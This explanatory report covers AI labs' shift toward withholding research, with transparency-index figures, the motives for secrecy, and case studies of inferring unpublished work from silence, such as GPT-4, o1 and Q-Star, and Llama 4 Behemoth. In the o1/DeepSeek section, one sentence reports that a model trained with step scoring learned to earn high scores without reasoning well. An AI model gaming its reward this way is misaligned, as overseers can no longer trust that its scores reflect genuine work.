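In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper on the model's design at the same time, but released the weights of only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

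The GPT-4 report of March 2023 ran to about 100 pages, mostly on test results and risks. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict text, then refined with human feedback. It withheld almost everything else about how it had built the model, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

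The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about three of its models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their total is the usual measure of its size.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Described but not released | Described but not released | General categories only |
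| Computing used in training | Not stated | Published | Withheld |
| Weights | Released over nine months | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI stopped releasing weights in 2020, three years before it stopped describing its methods. An observer who treated openness as a single quantity would have dated the change to 2020 or 2023, depending on which of the two they looked at.

### Google's stricter rules

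Google tightened its rules more gradually, and mostly out of public view. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told his staff they could share papers only after the work had gone into products. The Washington Post reported this in May. Google's own reports soon reflected the change. In 2022, Google disclosed that PaLM, then its largest language model, had 540 billion parameters. When it introduced PaLM 2 in May 2023, it withheld the size of the largest version and the details of its architecture.

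The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He adds that outsiders might think he had been "publishing just fine". Tracking his papers would not have revealed the change in policy.

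Four weeks later the Financial Times reported on DeepMind's publication rules, citing seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

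According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, but Carlini had already described the same trend under his own name. He did not mention an embargo, so only the newspaper's sources support the six-month figure.

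Six months is a long delay in this industry, even though peer review often takes as long. Kahn (2026) notes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that in June 2026 Google was preparing to release its next leading model about four months after the last one. By the time an embargo ends and competitors can read about a method, DeepMind may have already improved on it.

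### Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In February 2024 Albergotti described Meta as the only large American lab that still made its research public. Meta also let almost anyone download its Llama models. But in July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as it worked toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

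Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, never had a period of publishing how it built its best models. It told Albergotti that it would publish all its safety research but was holding back findings on capabilities. Carlini, who moved there from DeepMind, gives a similar account. He says Anthropic doesn't regard training the best models as research, so it doesn't publish that work, but it does publish safety research because everyone needs it. There is therefore no earlier series of papers on Anthropic's training methods from which to measure a gap.

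Musk's company xAI released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, shortly after he sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. But when it released Grok 3 a year later, it withheld the weights and published no detailed report on how it had trained the model.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Under this plan, it has no earlier products to describe in system cards and little commercial reason to advertise its progress, so its silence is better evidence of its business model than of its results.

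Labs have also tried to limit what others publish about them. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets (relayed in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). An independent evaluation can therefore have gaps that the lab created.

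### Measuring the withdrawal

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on how much they disclose about their leading models, giving one point for each of 100 indicators a company meets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Much of this rise and fall may come from changes in method. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, and each disclosed new information on more than 16 indicators on average. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others. The researchers also kept only nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. They deliberately made some indicators harder to meet, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less.

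The scores for individual companies are more informative. The harder questions alone might explain why OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta submitted a report in both years, so a refusal to take part cannot explain the drop. The French company Mistral fell further, by 37 points, but it did not submit a report in 2025. Some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

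The index also measures much more than scientific openness. Only 34 of its indicators concern the data, computing and other resources that go into a model, while others cover topics such as terms of use and whistleblower protection. A lab could publish 200 good papers and still score badly if none of them described its leading product. The 2025 edition assessed models that the companies or researchers chose in May 2025, so it doesn't cover changes in 2026.

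Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a wider group of models, selected as notable by the research organization Epoch AI. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for only four. In 2020 the two numbers were about equal. This is good evidence that labs are releasing less code, although the totals depend on which models Epoch selects, and the list can't include models known only inside a lab.

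Secrecy has also distorted the AI Index's charts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped reporting parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which makes it look as if models stopped growing. Epoch can use a lab's hardware or a model's test scores to estimate how much computing the lab used, and those estimates have kept rising.

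### Counting papers

Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many AI papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. If he is right, the number of papers may have changed little, much as the *Physical Review* kept printing fission papers for a year after Breit's committee began removing the sensitive ones.

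The available counts fit this description. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds that industry-funded papers fell from 11 per cent of those at leading AI conferences in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022. But the five conferences that *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers grew from 5,921 papers to 6,995 over the same period. If the same percentages applied there, the number of industry-funded papers would have fallen only from about 650 to about 630. By 2024 the five conferences published 12,026 papers, twice as many as in 2020, so industry's share could have fallen by almost half without any drop in the number of its papers.

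The papers that companies still present at conferences have become easier to reproduce. Among all experimental papers at the five conferences, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. Since 2018, papers with an industry author have tended to describe their experiments more fully than purely academic ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work, on subjects that no longer give a company an advantage. Companies may have stopped submitting work they wanted to protect, so these papers alone cannot show that industry has become more open.

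Highly cited papers show a sharper change. According to Stanford HAI, companies working without universities produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024. Papers that companies wrote with universities are counted separately, and Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, so at least one of its papers must have been joint work. Some of the decline may therefore reflect more collaboration, and the 2024 list may change as newer papers gain citations. Still, a fall of about two-thirds is what one would expect if companies were holding back their most useful results.

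Startups appear to publish even less. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a preprint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team on 317 private AI companies, each worth more than a billion dollars. The team found 2,077 papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

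Ioannidis's figures understate how much AI companies disclose, because he did not count blog posts or technical reports. Most employees of a large company are not researchers, and a paper with 50 authors usually has only one or two in the leading positions. His list covers private startups, so it leaves out Google and Meta. The study shows that few startups take part in conventional scientific publishing, but many of them never did, so it can't show how many have withdrawn.

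### What the labs still publish

American labs now publish much more about how their models behave than about how they made them. The table shows the share of indicators that seven companies satisfied in five parts of the 2025 transparency index. "Model information" includes size and architecture, and "mitigations" are measures to prevent harm.

| Company | Sources of data | Compute | Model information | Risks | Mitigations |
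|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 11% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic score well on risks and mitigations mainly because of their system cards, but these leave a good deal out. Wan and colleagues found that no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure performance. This is a serious omission, since a model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. According to AI News's summary of the 2026 AI Index, leading labs consistently report results on standard capability tests but mostly omit standard tests of safety and fairness. Labs run their own safety tests, but they rarely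 report the results in a form that lets outsiders compare models across companies.

Frontier labs still publish detailed research on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic published a long investigation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic and plans rhyming words several steps ahead. The paper did not explain how Anthropic had trained the model.

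Labs also publish mathematical proofs that their models find, because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model. In July 2025 OpenAI released its model's gold-medal-level solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems but said very little about its methods. Google DeepMind had announced a similar result, at silver-medal level, in July 2024, and described AlphaProof, the main system behind it, in *Nature* about 16 months later, in November 2025. An observer who concluded after a year that DeepMind was keeping the method secret would have been wrong.

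Labs also still publish on scientific applications, though they decide how much to release. In May 2024, DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but did not release the code. Many scientists protested, and in November the company released the code, along with weights for academic use. Kahn reports that DeepMind still has a large team working on science, although people sense that science is less of a priority than it was before ChatGPT. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold 2 paper to other projects over the past year, including some to Gemini. Researchers who move to a product team are likely to write fewer papers even if nobody forbids them to publish.

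Google also releases smaller models that people can download. One of them, Gemma 4, was built from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Outsiders can examine these models for clues about Google's methods, although they may lack whatever makes the larger models better.

Leading American labs mainly withhold their models' architecture, training data, training recipes and the amount of computing used. A training recipe is the sequence of steps that turns data into a finished model, including the choice of examples and the settings at each stage. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed how much computing they used in the final training run, and only IBM released code for training its model. Wan and colleagues note that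 companies were most secretive about the models that probably used the most computing.

### The reasons for withholding

Competition is the best-supported reason for the withdrawal. Google restricted papers within three months of ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 a month later. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Patents offer little protection. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can publish a discovery and still own it, while AI companies gain little by revealing a technical advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody pays Google to use it, according to the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla.

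The companies that disclose most also have less to lose by it. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history. It reported that its Granite 3 model with eight billion parameters had cost about $10 million to build, far less than the leading labs spend on their models. Wan and colleagues take IBM's score as evidence that openness depends largely on a company's own choices. It does, but openness is an easier choice for a company whose methods few leading competitors would want to copy.

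Safety is harder to assess as a reason for silence, because labs often have a competitive reason to withhold the same work. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. A year later it told Albergotti that it held back such findings for competitive reasons. Both statements may be sincere. Separating the two motives would require cases where one would lead a lab to publish and the other to withhold.

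DeepMind's embargo looks commercial, since a dangerous method will probably still be dangerous in six months, but a six-month lead over competitors is valuable. The staged release of GPT-2 is a better example of a safety decision, because OpenAI had no plans to sell the model it was withholding. Safety also seems a more convincing reason for withholding models than for withholding papers. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about releasing some of their models at all.

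The risk of lawsuits probably explains part of the secrecy about training data. Authors, artists and publishers have sued several AI companies for training on their work, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. A company that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. In November 2022, four months before the GPT-4 report, programmers sued OpenAI over its use of their code, so the company already had reason to be careful.

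But lawsuits can't explain everything that labs withhold about data. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 was already vague, identifying two large collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". Most companies that keep their weights secret also withhold the total size of their training data. That figure would hardly help an author prove that a company had copied a particular book, but it would be more useful to a competitor trying to work out how the model was trained.

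DeepMind apparently also withheld research to avoid embarrassing Google or starting a quarrel with a competitor, motives that companies seldom admit to. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab held back results unflattering to Gemini and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, neither of which would have given away a valuable method. Reports on risk can also create legal trouble, because a customer who suffers harm could use them to show that the company knew of the danger.

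Secrecy may make it harder for labs to recruit and keep staff, as Sutskever's remark about recruitment implied. DeepMind's share of new research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, according to figures that the data company Zeki gave to Nolan. Zeki's founder noted that the fall coincided with the stricter publication rules. But a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, which does not publish its methods for training models either. Pay, company shares and the chance to work on the best models seem to have mattered more than the freedom to publish. If so, one of the main pressures on companies to publish has weakened.

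### Chinese labs

Chinese companies have continued to publish much of what their American competitors keep secret. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering, but disclosed little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek's earlier report on V3, the model underlying R1, gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of hours the chips had run.

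This openness has limits. In the table above, DeepSeek and Alibaba score far higher than OpenAI on model information, but they reveal little about where their data came from. Alibaba scores zero on both risks and mitigations. A researcher can download Alibaba's models and study their design, but would know more about how OpenAI tested its model for dangerous abilities.

Meta's scores are closer to DeepSeek's than to OpenAI's, which suggests that the contrast has more to do with releasing weights than with nationality. A company that lets people download a model can hardly hide the model's size or basic architecture, because users need both to run it. OpenAI released two models with open weights in August 2025 but kept its best ones closed. The difference between the countries still matters in practice, because China's leading labs have released the weights of models near the top of their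 range and most of America's have not. Stanford HAI says it can't fully confirm how American and Chinese models compare in training compute, because the American developers have not reported theirs.

Chinese companies also appear often in conference proceedings. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 544 papers from Alibaba and 203 from Tencent, compared with 98 from Meta and 57 from Google. Google's figure is far too low to be its whole output, so the choice of conferences or the method of identifying authors' employers must have affected the ranking. The ranking is better evidence that Alibaba and Tencent publish a lot than that Google publishes little.

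DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy provides only a temporary advantage against a disruptive technology, and that the company loses little by publishing, which gives its engineers a sense of achievement. A company that is behind also has commercial reasons to be open. It can attract users who would otherwise choose a better-known product, and it has fewer secrets that the leaders don't already know.

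If that is an important reason, Chinese labs should become more secretive about the models they expect to rival the best. Alibaba has already done this to some extent. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company had launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without releasing the weights. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025 while releasing many smaller models, so Qwen4-Max continued an existing policy. It would have looked like a sudden change only to an observer who expected all of Alibaba's models to be open and had not followed the largest ones separately.

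## Does the silence of AI labs reveal secret capability work?

Frontier labs withhold most of what they learn about training better models, so an outsider might reasonably ask whether they are making the most progress on the subjects they don't publish about. Enough of these silences have now ended to check that suspicion against what the labs were doing at the time.

### Two ways to read the silence

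If a lab's researchers publish a promising paper, name the obvious next experiment and then publish nothing about it, their silence suggests that the experiment succeeded. The lab would want to keep a success from rivals, but it would gain little by hiding a failure, and somebody might have mentioned the failure in a later paper. Silence also suggested success after the Berkeley physicists announced element 93.

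The labs' publication rules strengthen this argument. DeepMind's embargo applied to "strategic" papers, and Anthropic holds back its findings on capabilities but not on safety. To apply such rules, managers must sort research by how much it would help a competitor, and they release the research that would help less. An outsider can compare those releases with what the lab used to publish and roughly infer what the managers consider valuable.

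The counterargument is that commercial secrecy covers everything, including failures and half-finished work. Albergotti reported that in early 2024 top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers altogether. A ban on publishing covers mediocre results as well as excellent ones. If a lab withholds 95 per cent of its successful projects and 85 per cent of the others, its silence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, making it almost as uninformative as a Soviet physicist's silence in 1950.

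Failures also go unpublished because few people get credit for writing them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company's reasoning model, is unusual in having a section on unsuccessful attempts. And companies sometimes shelve good ideas. Albergotti recalls that IBM came up with the reduced instruction set processor in 1975 but set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and developed it, and such processors now run practically every smartphone.

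Which argument is better depends on how often researchers stop publishing on promising subjects for reasons other than secrecy. Nobody seems to have counted. The table lists four cases, but they are not a fair sample, because people remember the silences that ended in a famous product and forget the subjects that researchers dropped.

| | GPT-4 | OpenAI's reasoning models | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | DeepMind's language models |
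|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last open paper | GPT-3, May 2020 | Step-by-step verification, May 2023 | Llama 3, July 2024 | Chinchilla, March 2022 |
| Length of silence | 34 months | 15 months | Six weeks from preview to reports of delay | 20 months |
| What outsiders believed | OpenAI was stuck, or was hiding a great advance | OpenAI had combined a language model with search | Meta would soon release it | DeepMind was showing restraint, failing or busy elsewhere |
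| How they learned more | Rumours, executives' remarks, Bing | Leaks and a hiring announcement | Press reports | Google's announcements |
| What emerged | A much better model | A much better way to solve hard problems | No release | Gemini, roughly level with GPT-4 |

### GPT-4

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI published papers on models that write code and on training with human feedback, but nothing on a larger successor to GPT-3. In *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley*, Romero (2022) wrote that the company had been "super shy" about GPT-4 for two years.

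Late in 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum tried to interpret this silence in a question titled *Is there a news tracker about GPT-4*. The user pointed out that OpenAI had released a new GPT every year from 2018 to 2020, and thought the company was either stuck or hiding extreme progress, perhaps to avoid speeding up a race to build general AI. Someone replied that OpenAI was not totally locked down and that developments so extreme would come out.

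The gap was less strange than it looked. The first three models had appeared about a year apart on average, so the test used earlier gives roughly a 7 per cent chance that the fourth would not appear before the end of 2022. But two intervals are too few to establish a rate. Each model was also far larger than the one before, so a longer wait was to be expected.

According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI therefore had a finished GPT-4 to hide only in the last seven months of its 34-month silence. The forum user asked during those seven months, when "hiding progress" was much closer to the truth than "stuck". Someone who inferred hidden progress from the same missing paper a year earlier would have been wrong.

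Outsiders learned more from people and products. Those who followed AI had known for a year or more before the launch that a model called GPT-4 was coming (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted in September 2021 that it might improve on GPT-3 through efficiency and better data rather than size. From February 2023, anyone who tried Microsoft's new Bing search engine was using an early version of GPT-4. People had largely assumed this, but Microsoft didn't confirm it until five weeks later (GeekWire, *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*).

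The rumours were much less reliable about what GPT-4 was like. One widely shared claim gave it 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3. Altman called this "complete bullshit", as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports. Because of OpenAI's silence, people could not check the number themselves.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study of how to pick out correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained two kinds of reward model, a model that scores solutions written by another model. One kind learned only from whether the final answer was right, while the other learned from about 800,000 solution steps that people had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. For each problem, the solution-writing model produced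 up to 1,860 solutions, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on individual steps selected a correct answer for 78 per cent of the problems, clearly more than the one trained on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between solutions. They could also have used the scores for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good work so that it does more of the same. They called this "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out. OpenAI published nothing about that step until 12 September 2024, when it announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning.

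This case supports the argument from silence better than any other, but the silence was neither unusually long nor complete. *Let's Verify Step by Step* appeared 19 months after OpenAI's previous important paper on mathematical reasoning, from October 2021, and o1 followed 15 months later. In July 2024, three of Lightman's co-authors helped write a paper on training models to produce solutions that people can check more easily. Anyone tracking the authors by name would have seen some of them still publishing on a closely related subject.

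Outsiders learned of OpenAI's Q-Star project from a leak, which The Information and Reuters reported in November 2023, just after the company's board had fired and reinstated Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on anonymous sources, who said that the model could do grade-school mathematics and that a letter had warned the board of a discovery that might threaten humanity. Reuters could not verify the model's abilities and had not seen the letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that a source told The Verge the board never received one.

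The model's reported ability to do grade-school sums was also puzzling, because OpenAI had published a score of 78 per cent on much harder problems six months earlier. The excitement made sense only if the model had learned in a new way.

Within two days, Lambert (2023), an AI researcher, guessed in *The Q∗ hypothesis* that OpenAI was making a model explore branching lines of reasoning, scoring each step and training on the results. He drew on published papers and on six months of off-the-record talk among specialists about models that score steps. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q∗ project* reached a similar conclusion by comparing OpenAI's papers with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion by searching through possible moves.

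Understanding AI also treated a hire as a clue. In mid-2023 OpenAI recruited Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and Diplomacy, and Brown said he would try to make their methods "truly general". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and until recently Brown's colleague, wrote that OpenAI had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that".

These guesses were right about the subject and about reinforcement learning, but probably wrong about the search. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave detailed test scores for o1 but only an outline of its training. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Specialists were therefore still guessing how o1 worked after its launch. *o1 tutorial*, the slides for a lecture on the subject by the computer scientist Sasha Rush, lists its sources as discussions with experts,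 the public literature and rumours from social media.

Lambert reconsidered that December. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that o1 might write a single long chain of reasoning, having trained mostly on problems whose answers a computer could check. A month later, DeepSeek published a method much like this. Its researchers had tried step scoring and tree search without success. With step scoring, the model learned to earn high scores without reasoning well, and retraining the reward model to stop this took more computing. Tree search worked poorly because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of chess.

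OpenAI may have trained o1 differently, so DeepSeek's results can't establish how o1 works, but they do show a limit of the argument from silence. The last open paper correctly indicated where OpenAI was making progress, but a rival who followed its method could have spent months on step scoring for little benefit.

### Silences that covered trouble

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. The company said the model had nearly two trillion parameters and beat several leading models on tests of mathematics and science. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. By July, according to The New York Times, Meta's new superintelligence group was discussing whether to abandon the model, and Meta did not release it.

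Without those reports, an outsider could easily have suspected that Meta was withholding a model because it was too powerful to share. Meta had written a long paper about Llama 3 and released the weights of its largest version, then fallen silent about an even larger model. That same July, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The more likely explanation for the silence was that the larger model wasn't good enough to be worth releasing.

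In 2024, OpenAI did not publish its reasoning methods, which were working, or explain its work on a very large conventional model code-named Orion, which was disappointing. A reader of its papers could not have told which project was going well. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* notes that by late 2024 several leading labs were seeing diminishing returns from scaling up conventional training. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

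DeepMind's quiet period has also been interpreted as deliberate restraint. In spring 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res, published *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, which praised the company for attracting less attention to its work than it had between 2013 and 2016. He argued that there was a "very solid chance" that this was deliberate, and suspected that DeepMind was also withholding research. He thought such restraint was good for the world because publicity encouraged an arms race. He acknowledged that DeepMind might instead be working less on language models, or have results that were harder to promote.

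The commenters disagreed about whether DeepMind had been silent, and why. One thought it was silent because it was failing, and another had heard rumours that its best model was well behind GPT-4. A third argued that it had focused on specialised research instead of consumer products. Others denied that it had been quiet, and listed well-publicised systems such as Gato, AlphaCode and AlphaFold.

Commercial caution at Google, which was somewhat behind, fits the evidence now public better than restraint does. Google tightened its publication rules in February 2023 to protect its products. That December it launched Gemini, whose largest version was about as good as GPT-4, then nine months old. DeepMind was also open about its general direction. *Possible OpenAI's Q∗ breakthrough* quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, telling WIRED that Gemini would combine some strengths of AlphaGo-type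 systems with those of language models. Hassabis had publicly described much the same idea that outsiders later tried to infer from OpenAI's silence, yet OpenAI was first to release a reasoning model.

According to one commenter, DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in the year GPT-3 came out but didn't disclose this for another year. The commenter was probably referring to Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in December 2021. Few people seem to have drawn any conclusion from DeepMind's silence at the time.

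### What carried the information?

In these cases, no gap in the literature led outsiders to the right answer before other evidence did. At the time of the Q-Star leak, OpenAI had been silent about reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning for less than six months, and writing a paper could easily have taken that long. Brown's announcement, months before the leak, was a better early clue because he stated what he intended to work on.

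The open papers still mattered as background, because they helped Lambert and others work out what OpenAI might be building once journalists had reported that the project involved mathematics. Without the leak, the same readers would have had many possible next steps to consider. Lightman and colleagues had also tried retraining their reward model repeatedly as new labels arrived. The process proved unstable, and they recommended it as "a compelling direction for future research". OpenAI published little about that direction either, but there is no sign that it led to anything like o1. A reader who took every lack of follow-up papers as a sign of success would have flagged both directions.

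Products and press reports also gave better dates. In late August 2024, *Coming soon to a computer near you* (Buntz, 2024) relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI was racing to launch a model called Strawberry, previously known as Q-Star. OpenAI announced o1 sixteen days later. Flerov had no product launches to watch, so he relied on the journals.

Leaks produce false positives too. In January 2025 a rumour spread on social media that OpenAI had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Nolan (2025) reported Altman's denial in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. The models that OpenAI released over the following months were better than their predecessors but fell far short of AGI. Altman had also tried to lower expectations two years earlier, when OpenAI had GPT-4 but had not yet released it. His denial of AGI was accurate both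 times, so listeners could infer little from it about how good the unreleased model was.

### Results without methods

Since 2025, outsiders have had less need to infer that labs have stronger models than they have released, because the labs have begun announcing what their unreleased models can do. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The company said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

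Brown later told TechCrunch that OpenAI had new general-purpose techniques for teaching skills that are hard to check automatically. TechCrunch also reported that the system started several agents, which explored different ideas at the same time, and then chose the best answer. Competitors could learn from this which problem OpenAI had made progress on, but it was far too little information to repeat the work.

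The silence before the announcement was too short to notice by the test used earlier. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans*, Alex Wei of OpenAI describes the project as "a mad dash" that began only a few months before the competition.

Keeping OpenAI's method secret did not stop others from matching its result. In November 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that reached gold-medal level on the same Olympiad, along with a paper explaining how it worked.

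An announced result gives outsiders a minimum estimate of a model's ability, but the lab chooses which results to announce. The lab need not reveal how many other problems the model failed to solve, how many attempts it made or how much computing it used. Announcements can also mislead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI once posted that internal models had found solutions to ten problems marked as open. Many readers thought the models had produced new proofs, but they had mostly found existing solutions in the literature. OpenAI's models have since produced more than ten original solutions.

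In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Erdős expected that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, attributes the result to connecting two previously unrelated fields. The published proof explains the geometry in full but not how OpenAI trained the model, so it disclosed a method to mathematicians but only a result to rival labs.

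The same thing happened in October with 3-SAT, a basic computer science problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied at once, when each condition involves up to three yes-or-no choices. With *n* choices, trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that even the best method takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. On 26 October OpenAI released an algorithm that refuted this, with a computer-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

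Anthropic then posted its own algorithm. The company said an internal Claude model had found the central idea on 16 October without human input. Anthropic therefore had a solution to one of the best-known questions in the field for the ten days before OpenAI's release, and it published nothing that hinted at this.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

The leading labs plainly have stronger models than the ones they sell, but an announcement alone doesn't show how much stronger they are. A lab may announce a proof from a model it has had for months or from one it finished training the week before. The better-documented cases suggest a lead of months rather than years.

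GPT-4 is the clearest example. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, three months before launching ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in about the top tenth. OpenAI refined GPT-4 for months after training, but this did little for its exam results, and it did about as well on multiple-choice questions before the refinement as after. Most of the improvement that surprised the public in March 2023 had therefore probably existed since August.

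When OpenAI announced o1, outsiders could see part of the gap between its internal and public models. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved about 12 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. The finished o1 solved 74 per cent, but OpenAI released only an early version that solved 45 per cent, so the public was still well behind after the launch. TechCrunch dates the breakthrough behind o1 to 2023, at least eight months before release, although the first working version of a technique is not a finished model.

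A delay of a few months can thus hide a large difference in ability or a small one. Meta's unreleased Behemoth model, for example, was apparently not much better than what Meta already had. An outsider cannot tell which has happened from the length of the silence or the size of the model.

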